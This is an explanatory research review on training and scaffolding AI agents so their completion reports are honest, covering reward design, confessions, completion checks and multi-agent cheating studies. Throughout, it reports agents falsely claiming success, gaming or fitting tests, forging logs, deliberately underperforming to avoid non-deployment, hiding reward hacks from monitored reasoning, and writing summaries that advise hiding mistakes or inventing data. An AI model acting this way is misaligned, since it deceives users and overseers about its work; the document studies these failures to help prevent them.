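| Logic, two-level proofs | 77% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after practice | 86% | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 66% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after practice | 77% | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 73.5% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 70.8% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
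| School mathematics | 70.1% | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs with a ratio just below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model got better at the honest task during training. This is the race in the title, since the model's success rate has to rise far enough before bluffs crowd out its honest attempts.

To show that improvement was the cause, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but getting better no longer raised it. On the easier logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four runs with the real check fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, which took the ratio past 1. All the lottery runs collapsed. Across nine matched pairs of runs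 at ratios below 1, five of the runs with the real check survived and none of the lottery runs did.

The simple comparison leaves out the correct programs in the training set. On those, CORRECT is the right answer, and each one pushes the model towards the same word that it can use as a bluff elsewhere. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

*p̃r* / *b* > 1 + κ

where κ measures that extra push and *p̃* is the success rate weighted towards the cases in which the model still gives both answers. The extra push is large at first and fades once the model has settled on its answers to the correct programs. Runs a little above 1 therefore get worse before they get better. The code models fell almost to zero honesty at a ratio of 1.25 and were still recovering when training ended, so anyone who had stopped those runs early would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the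 reward.

Rewarding the honest answer too heavily causes the opposite problem. At a reward ratio of 2, the code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy, which a designer who counted only the bugs found would have missed.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward, with the check in place, and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. When they tried this on the harder logic puzzles, models that had practised first stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward. Models trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at 20% to 47%. The safest option, where the task allows it, is to give no reward for unchecked claims. In the logic puzzles, the model could prove either answer, and it stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout the runs that rewarded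 only proofs.

The collapsed models still had the information they had stopped reporting. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish statements that follow from statements that don't. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92% to 99% of the time. This is a good reason to call the behaviour bluffing, although it doesn't show how the models used the information when they answered.

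The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and gave single answers instead of working through long tasks, and most of the ratios in the table are based on one run, so we shouldn't expect the same thresholds in a large agent. But a designer can easily do the calculation before training starts, by measuring how often the agent succeeds at the checked option and comparing that option's average reward with the reward for the unchecked claim.

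### Penalising false claims

A designer can also make a false claim cost more than an admission. This table compares a reward based only on the outcome with one that subtracts 3 for a false claim:

| What happens | Outcome only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The work is good and the agent claims success | 1 | 1 |
| The work is bad and the agent claims success | 0 | −3 |
| The agent admits failure | 0 | 0 |

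If the work has a chance *c* of being good, claiming success earns *c* − 3(1 − *c*) on average, or 4*c* − 3, which is positive only when *c* is above 75%. With a penalty of λ, the agent should claim success only when *c* is above λ/(1 + λ), so the threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer.

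The rule works well for an agent that can tell its good work from its bad. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time but can't tell which attempts succeeded. With a penalty of 3, claiming success loses 0.2 on average, so the agent scores best by reporting failure on every task. This is a real risk for coding agents, because the confidence estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected were little better than guessing at identifying bad changes.

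Bottman and Oblomkov tested almost exactly this case in their school mathematics runs. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered. The ratios of 0.94 and 0.78 in the table correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9. The model kept answering most problems with the smaller penalty, but both runs with the larger one ended with it saying "I don't know" to at least four problems in five. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite Mohamadi and colleagues, who saw a model refuse too often for a time under one penalty and collapse completely into refusal under a harsher one. Starting with a small penalty therefore makes sense, as does watching how often the agent reports failure on tasks it can do.

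A check that wrongly rejects good work also raises how confident an agent must be before it gains by claiming success. Suppose a check rejects one in ten pieces of good work. An agent whose work has an 80% chance of being good has only a 72% chance of passing. With a penalty of 3, it gets more reward on average by reporting failure, even though its work is usually good.

An agent that gets a reward of 0.2 for honestly admitting failure can collect it on every task by giving up at once. A reward of zero is safer, unless the designer can confirm from the action log that the agent made a serious attempt.

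The penalty also needs a reliable way to tell what the agent claimed. If an LLM judge reads the closing message, training may favour vague messages that the judge doesn't count as claims. The scaffold can prevent this by requiring the agent to choose "done" or "not done" at the end of each run. The designer still has to decide how to score a run that ends without either.

### Scoring stated confidence against the outcome

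An agent can give more information by stating a probability than by choosing between "done" and "not done". The reward has to depend on how well that probability matches the outcome, because rewarding high confidence would only produce high confidence, as with the self-grades discussed earlier.

Damani and colleagues did this with a reward equal to correctness minus squared error. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the confidence that the model states. The reward is

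*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The squared error is known as the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of being right. If it outputs a confidence of 0.3, its reward is 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, an average of 0.09. If it outputs 1.0, its reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of −0.4.

In general, if the true chance is *c*, the average reward is

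*c*² − (*q* − *c*)²

The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence, which is zero when *q* equals *c*. The first term rises with *c*, so the model also gains by finding better answers. If a designer scored only the confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that were sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Some scoring rules still have this problem. The logarithmic rule, a common alternative to squared error, has no limit on its penalty for a confident mistake. Under this rule, an honest model with a 0.3 chance of being right would receive an average reward of about −0.31, while a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favours both accuracy and honest confidence if the scoring rule is bounded and correctness has enough weight.

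In their experiment, adding the squared error greatly improved calibration at little cost in accuracy. In the AUROC columns, 0.5 again means guessing.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on new tasks | AUROC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

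The gain in AUROC matters more, because a simple correction could have fixed the first model's overconfidence but not its AUROC. Training on mathematics gave similar results, with calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10. Instructions were much less effective, as asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and squared error and also draws on the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

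On new tasks, an error of 0.21 is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

For an agent, *y* is the result of the outcome check, so the agent learns to predict whether its work will pass. If a trick reliably gets failed work past the check, an agent that uses it gets the highest reward by stating a confidence close to 1. Scoring confidence can therefore make an agent more honest only about failures the check detects.

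### An explicit option to stop

Sometimes an agent should report neither success nor failure, because the task is faulty. Zhong and colleagues tested a third option in ImpossibleBench, their set of impossible coding tasks. They told agents that found an error in the task to submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which immediately ended the run.

This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12% on software tasks whose tests contradicted each other. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The agents also solved slightly fewer of the original, possible tasks, presumably because they gave up on some they could have done.

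The size of the effect is surprising because agents had already been instructed to stop and point out faulty tests, though they had no way to act on this. Without the option, the scaffold returned each failed submission with a list of failed tests and required the agent to continue for a fixed number of turns. That loop encouraged cheating by itself. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Instructing an agent to report problems probably won't achieve much if the scaffold treats every report as another failure.

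This experiment didn't involve training. In training, an agent would soon stop using the option if doing so never earned a reward. A designer can build some faulty tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did, and reward the agent for flagging them. Suppose a correct flag and a correct solution each earn 1, and everything else earns 0. The agent then does best to flag a task whenever the chance that the task is faulty exceeds the agent's chance of solving it. If it has a 5% chance of solving a hard task, it earns more on average by flagging the task even when the chance of a fault is only 10%.

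Too many faulty tasks would teach an agent to give up on hard ones. Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect with unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% accuracy on answerable problems when half of its training problems were unanswerable, compared with about 55% when none were.

### Confessions

The remedies so far attach a reward or a penalty to the agent's main report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a separate report, or "confession", that the model writes after its main answer. The model is asked to list every instruction it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns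 another for the admission.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding a model for confessing to an anonymous tip line where culprits can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds. They argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even if the judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns more by cheating. Even if it could also trick the confession judge half the time, it would do better to confess as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

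OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the real length, and the judge increasingly accepted letters that broke the rule. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet when a letter broke the rule, the model admitted it more and more often, eventually in nearly 100% of cases.

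This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade the work can still reward an honest account of it, but weaker evidence that the confession reward caused the improvement. OpenAI didn't test a model with the same training on letters but none on confessions, and learning a trick may itself make a model better at recognising it.

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all runs, not just those in which the model misbehaved. The model would therefore have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it had misbehaved in half the runs, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them. To judge how far to trust a clean confession, a supervisor also needs to know how often the model misbehaved.

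Most of the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A small reproduction of the letter experiment with Qwen3 models supports this explanation, because making the models number every word before confessing removed most of the incorrect confessions. Confessions are therefore likely to be better at exposing deliberate shortcuts than honest errors. An agent that wrongly believes it issued a refund won't report the failure. Confessions were also easy to defeat in the reproduction. When the instructions ordered the model to claim full compliance, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

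Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had less success with similar channels. They gave a model a marked block of text and trained it to be honest there. They tried giving the block an unusual writing style, and even trained the model to lie in its ordinary answers to the same questions. None of this worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. If the model concealed something in its ordinary answers, it tended to conceal it in the block too. General honesty training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% in five new settings, three of which used models trained to lie.

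Another research group's experiment also suggests that such training works only where the model would otherwise have lied. The group's model already reported honestly on its own answers, and training it on more honest reports had almost no effect in later tests. This makes OpenAI's results harder to interpret, because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. OpenAI found no deliberate omissions among the untrained model's missed confessions either, so the training may have made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. OpenAI's researchers reply that they measured the improvement with a judge and questions not used in training, so the model hadn't just learned to please one grader. A thorough confession is still useful to a supervisor, but testing whether a separate channel makes a model honest would require cases where the untrained model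 lies in its confessions.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved round of training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. But confessions became less candid in one test, where the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted that the answers were wrong without saying why, which is a serious omission for a designer who cares about motives.

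The argument from ease also weakens as cheating becomes subtler. Suppose a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing tampering that the model doesn't mention, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession inaccurate. The model then gets more reward on average by admitting a minor fault and leaving out the tampering. OpenAI's researchers are trying to counter this with heavier penalties for omissions and more computing power for the judge. I expect confessions to work best when a short admission is easy to confirm, such as that the model edited a test or didn't open a file.

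A shop could use confessions to decide which of its refund agent's conversations to audit first. But confessions cover only the questions someone thought to ask. Barak and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning, which has no such fixed form, may reveal problems nobody anticipated.

### Penalising what the agent admits

Written reasoning is useful for this purpose partly because training usually doesn't reward or punish its content. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an exception, a small training run unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

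Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model's use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone reading only its reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures suggest that silent hacks increased about fourfold. If there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent, and a 26% rise would bring the total to 126, with about 46 silent. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed hacks.

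In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence about hacking in the penalized run, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in another model.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A designer can still penalise a shortcut that shows up in the outcome check or the action log. If it shows up only in the reasoning, it is better to fix the check so that the shortcut no longer passes, and not to penalise the model for admitting it.

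## Completion checks in agent scaffolds

Most organisations that use an AI agent can't change how its developer trained it, but they can change the scaffold that runs it. By default, the agent decides when its work is finished. With a completion check, the agent can ask to stop, but the scaffold ends the run as completed only if the outcome passes the check.

### One run, from request to verdict

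Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how to build such a check in Claude Code. A stop hook runs each time the agent finishes responding. If the hook blocks the stop, it must send the model an explanation of why it should continue. Another hook runs when an agent tries to mark a task as completed. In the reference's example, this hook runs the project's tests. If any fail, the task stays open and the agent gets a message to fix them first.

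Suppose the shop asks its refund agent to refund 12 returned orders. The scaffold has a query that checks for exactly one correct refund per order, and it allows three failed checks. It lists the job as "not completed" until a check passes.

1. The agent works through the orders and writes, "All 12 refunds are done." The scaffold treats this as a request to stop and runs the query.
2. The query finds 10 refunds. The scaffold blocks the stop and returns the evidence, which is that orders 4417 and 4431 have no refund.
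3. The agent refunds order 4417, but the payment for order 4431 fails because the customer's card has expired. The agent writes, "Both are now fixed."
4. The query finds 11 refunds. The scaffold blocks the stop again and names order 4431.
5. The agent makes no further tool call and writes, "I have verified the refund for order 4431." The query still finds 11.
6. That was the third failed check. The scaffold ends the run as "not completed", records the 11 confirmed refunds, and passes order 4431 to a member of staff.

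All three of the agent's messages were false, and none affected the verdict. The agent could have saved time by reporting the expired card at step 3, so the scaffold should also accept requests to stop when the agent reports that the task can't be finished. It can grant these requests without checking the report, because the job stays "not completed" whether or not the agent is right.

An agent's turn can end without passing its completion check. After stop hooks have made Claude Code continue eight times in a row, it overrides the next block and ends the turn. The count returns to zero whenever the agent calls a tool, so this limit only stops an agent that keeps talking without calling tools. The developer has to set a separate budget for an agent that keeps trying and failing. Stop hooks also don't run if a user interrupts the agent or an error cuts off its connection to the model. A scaffold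 that assumed success unless a check failed would count all these runs as completed.

The agent must not be able to edit the check. In Anthropic's examples, the script that a hook runs is stored in the project folder, where an agent with permission to edit files might change it. Administrators can define a hook in central settings so that a project's settings can't disable it, but they still have to protect the script it runs.

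### Checklists and separate evaluators

One query may be enough to check a refund, but a large software project can have hundreds of requirements and take many sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* addresses work that lasts hours or days, with the model repeatedly restarting in a fresh context. ZenML's *LLMOps database* summarises Anthropic's solution, in which a first agent expands the user's request into a list of features and a coding agent builds them. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 features, each with test steps and an initial status of "passes: false".

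The first agent wrote the list in JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to alter or delete entries there than in ordinary formatted text. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of notes on the same post, adds that the coding agent may edit only the "passes" field. The agent therefore can't delete a difficult requirement, but it still decides whether its own work passes. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary with the same title as the post, agents often marked a feature as complete without testing it from end to end, so they might test a piece of code and miss a failure in the interface. Letting only the check write to the "passes" field would prevent agents from marking features as complete without this testing.

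In a later design, Anthropic divided the work between a planner, a generator that builds the application, and an evaluator. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, another summary, explains that agents are overconfident about their own work and overlook mediocre results, especially in design. InfoQ (2026) reports that a run takes 5 to 15 rounds of building and evaluation and can last up to four hours.

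A separate evaluator can still be overconfident, as Kaddour and colleagues found, because it may share the builder's blind spots.

The evaluator's evidence matters more than its independence. In Claude Code, a hook can be a program, a prompt to a model, or a subagent. The input to a stop hook includes the agent's closing message. A model that sees little else is judging the agent's account, and Advani found that LLM judges are swayed by confident language. A subagent that opens the files and runs the application has better evidence. A program is usually cheaper to run and more consistent, so it should decide whatever a query or a test can settle, and the model should judge matters such as whether a page is confusing. A model can also look for an input that breaks the application, and a program can then run that input to confirm the fault.

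Some parts of a scaffold become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company had the scaffold reset the context. Anthropic now gives this as an example of an assumption that can become outdated. With each new model, a developer can try removing such parts one at a time. The outcome check should stay, because it shows whether removing the others did any harm.

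### What agents do when no check will run

An agent may behave well under a check only because it expects the check. In 2026, researchers investigated what they call task gaming, in which a model does something that looks like completing a task but isn't. They mainly studied DeepSeek v4 Pro.

In the most realistic test, the agent had to cut the drawing time of charts on a web dashboard from about 250 milliseconds to under 150 without changing how the charts looked. It could run a script that measured both speed and appearance, but the automatic test that should have enforced these requirements was out of service, and the project's notes mentioned this. If the agent succeeded, it was supposed to mark the work ready, and the system would then adopt the change with no human review. If it failed, it was supposed to leave the work as a draft and undo its changes. Most models succeeded about one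 time in three.

In 2 of 77 runs, DeepSeek got under the time limit by spoiling the charts' appearance, noted in its reasoning that no test would catch this, and marked the work ready. To check whether the missing test was the cause, the researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before the decision. When they inserted a notice that the test was running again and now applied to this work, the model stopped falsely marking the work ready. A control notice saying that the test was still out of service had at most a minor effect, so the improvement came from the prospect of being tested rather than from a reminder that the test existed.

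This is strong evidence that a missing check can cause a false completion, but it comes from one rare run and doesn't show how often this happens.

The result differed in another run, where an overloaded machine made the measuring script unreliable. The script never gave a reading below 150, but the model added up some rough estimates, arrived at 149, and marked the work ready. When the researchers restarted this run from just before the decision, the model marked the work ready in 73 of 96 continuations (76%). With a notice that the test was back, it did so in 55 of 57 (96%), reasoning that the test would settle the question and that it could try again if the work failed. The check would have caught the false marks without deterring them. An agent that knows a check will follow may mark work ready mainly to have it tested.

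In a second task, the agent had to install a check that scanned every file for a common type of coding error and blocked any change until the errors were gone. The project already had 258 such errors. DeepSeek left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, usually by installing a check that scanned only changed files. Telling the model that a reviewer would check its work made this less common, but a simple pattern-matching script deterred it less than a senior engineer did. When the reviewer was a script, the model often guessed which command the script would look for and included that command in a form that still bypassed the errors.

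The researchers also tested GPT-OSS-120B on a similar task. It cheated less each time the announced review widened, from whether the files existed to their contents, then the whole change, and finally the agent's command history. When given a choice between two reviews after cheating, it almost always chose the one that would miss the problem. After an honest run, it always chose the more thorough one.

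Asking this model for a fuller account was much less effective. The model had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and it could cheat by reading the file that held the answer.

| What the model expected a grader to review | Runs in which it cheated | What it did in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only its answer | 41 of 98 | – |
| Its answer and a log of guesses, which it could edit | 45 of 94 | Forged entries in 26 |
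| Its answer and its own summary of its method | 50 of 89 | Described a legitimate method in 46 |

Cheating fell significantly when the researchers told the model that a grader would read all its commands. The agent can't rewrite the record of its commands, but it could falsify both the editable log and the summary.

All-or-nothing scoring made cheating more common in an artificial setting where DeepSeek had no legitimate way to get full marks. The model had to write a function that identifies prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required the function to reject 7. An honest solution earned 5/6 with partial credit and nothing under all-or-nothing scoring. DeepSeek fitted its code to the incorrect test more than ten times as often when there was no partial credit. The amount of partial credit made little difference. Giving the model a tool for asking the user a question also cut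 such cheating from 12.2% to 0.4%.

This is a reason for a scaffold to report "11 of 12 refunds confirmed" instead of just a failure, as long as the job stays marked "not completed".

An agent's good behaviour on checked tasks is weak evidence that it behaves well on unchecked ones. Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds and changes of address, and the shop checks every refund but no address changes. A low rate of false reports about refunds would tell the shop little about the accuracy of the agent's reports on address changes. The shop can check a random sample of the address changes and truthfully tell the agent that it may check any of them. If the shop announced checks but never ran them, it might still deter some cheating, but it would catch no honest mistakes.

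### A hidden condition and a stored claim

An independent developer built a small scaffold for a browser agent in which the agent's verdict doesn't affect the result. The developer fixed a success condition before each run and never showed it to the agent. When the agent stopped, the scaffold determined the result by checking the web page against that condition, and stored the agent's claim as data.

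The developer ran two models on four tasks, 20 times each. The table shows how many runs were false successes.

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a target number of elements | 18 | 20 |
| Use controls that change | 20 | 19 |
| Delete all elements but one | 12 | 2 |

None of the 160 runs ended with the agent correctly reporting failure. In 91 runs the agent claimed success but had failed, and 5 runs reached the step limit without a verdict. If the other 64 runs succeeded, the overall success rate was 40% and claims of success were right 41% of the time, so the claims were almost worthless as evidence.

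Two of the tasks produced 77 of the 91 false successes. When agents fail a short task nearly every time, the hidden condition may require more than the instructions do. Running a known good solution would help rule this out. The developer had already found five measurement errors in the scaffold, and nobody else had rerun the experiment.

Agents could report failure when it was obvious. When the developer cut off the session halfway through the login task, Mistral detected that the login page had returned and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

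On the login task, Llama-3.3-70B falsely reported success in 34 of 89 runs. In all 17 of those runs with detailed logs, it had logged in, seen the "Logout" link, correctly taken it as a sign of success, and then clicked it. A scaffold that tested the success condition after every action would have ended those runs while the agent was still logged in. Testing after every action only works if the condition can't be met before the task is finished. For example, if the condition required only one correct refund, the scaffold might stop a refund agent after the first of 12 orders.

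### What to reveal, and how many retries to allow

Hiding the condition makes it harder for an agent to fit its work to the check, but an agent that learns only that it failed may not know what to repair. The scaffold can reduce this problem by describing the fault without describing the check. With the message "Order 4431 has no refund", for example, the agent can make the repair without seeing the query. For code, the scaffold can describe the feature that failed and withhold the exact values in the test.

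After the agent has passed the first check, a second hidden check can run once and send its result only to the supervisor. A high failure rate on the second check would suggest that agents are fitting their work to the first.

More retries give an agent more chances to repair its work, but also more chances to get bad work past the check. Suppose an agent can do 60 of 100 tasks and has a 70% chance of finishing each of these correctly at each attempt. Each attempt at the other 40, which it can't do, has a 5% chance of a false pass.

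| Attempts allowed | Real successes | False passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 55 | 4 | 7% |
| 3 | 58 | 6 | 9% |
| 8 | 60 | 13 | 18% |

Going from three attempts to eight adds fewer than 2 real successes and nearly 8 false passes. In practice, the trade-off depends on the agent and the check, and an agent that learns from each failure would gain more from later attempts. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with Zhong and colleagues' results for repeated submissions. A developer can choose the attempt limit by auditing the passes at each attempt and stopping where most of the new passes are false.

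The scaffold has to enforce the limit itself. In the dashboard task, the researchers told agents that the work was cancelled and that nobody would keep it. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to reach the target, and Gemini did so even when told to end the session at once. DeepSeek and Kimi K2.7 Code each left failed work in place once, despite an instruction to undo it. If a failed run must leave no trace, the scaffold should restore the earlier version.

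### Subagents and notes carried forward

When an agent delegates part of a job, it receives the subagent's report and may pass it on unchecked. Claude Code lets a developer attach a hook that runs when a subagent finishes and can send the subagent back to work. The hook receives the location of the subagent's transcript, so it can compare the report with what the subagent did. It also receives the subagent's closing message, but Anthropic warns that in newer versions some subagents deliver their report through a separate tool. A check that reads only the closing message could miss the report.

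A scaffold that checks each subagent's work still needs to check the combined result. Two subagents might each refund the same order correctly, and only a query over all the refunds would show that the customer received the money twice. The scaffold should also wait for subagents that are still working, which Claude Code lists in the input to its stop hook.

On a long job, an agent also relies on its own reports. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it, a process called compaction. In September 2026, OpenAI published a report on summaries in which models had included instructions for the next stretch of work. Constantin writes that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, wrote summaries with instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without mentioning it.

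凤凰网's *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two agents. One was building a financial model and couldn't find the historical data the user had asked for. In its summary, it proposed making up plausible figures for 2024, disclosing this only if asked, and replying with only a link to the file. The other was compiling a directory of suppliers without internet access and noticed that its sources might not match their labels. In its summary, it advised against mentioning this in the final answer unless necessary.

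The later context did not act on the instruction in either case. OpenAI found the problem while monitoring training and reports that it has fixed it. An unreleased model in the company's Astra family had also added unauthorised instructions to 27 summaries, some of which told the next context to disregard its constraints. These cases show that an agent can pass on a false account of its work before any final report exists, but all the models were in training, so released agents may do this at a different rate.

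The scaffold can reduce this harm by storing the original request, the list of checks and their latest results in its own file, and giving that file to the model unchanged after each compaction. If the financial agent's checklist required every historical figure to match a source document, the model would still see that requirement after compaction, regardless of any recommendation in the summary. The scaffold should also keep the full transcript for an auditor, because the summary may leave out what the auditor needs.

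### Agents that can see each other's work

In a team of agents, whether one agent's work passes a check can change how the others behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test was wrong. They were told not to cheat, and they could write "ABORT" and explain the problem.

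Agents that worked alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated when the instructions left it out.

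Once the record contained a cheat, the label on it mattered a great deal. These figures come from several experiments with the same model, so small differences between them mean little:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
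| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The reviewer accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat gives little protection. The drop in the cheating rate from 94% to 34% is useful, but 34% is still about five times the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, most agents copied a cheat even though an automatic label marked it as rejected.

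Agents may cheat after seeing another agent's cheat either because its acceptance looks like permission or because it shows them a method that works. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the fact that agents copied rejected cheats supports the second. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a rejected cheat was still the only example of code that passed. The obvious fix is to keep rejected work out of the shared record so that other agents can't copy it, but Vaid didn't test this.

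After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A scaffold that starts a new context after a cheat should therefore remove most of the effect, at least if the notes don't recommend the trick.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted anything. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if the system had labelled it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, warnings held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. A similar note in the record, above an honest agent's code, had almost no effect. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after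 it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then.

These tasks all had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so ordinary teams may cheat much less. The model also matters, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports a similar result from 200 runs of Claude Code in a project with a planted test hack that appeared to have approval. No agent copied the hack, and none removed it. Mawer attributes the spread in Vaid's experiments to the rules for accepting work, but most of Vaid's agents ran a different model, which could explain the difference just as well. If a cheat gets past a completion check, later agents may leave it in place even if they don't imitate it, so after repairing the check, the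 team needs to search its existing work for the same trick.
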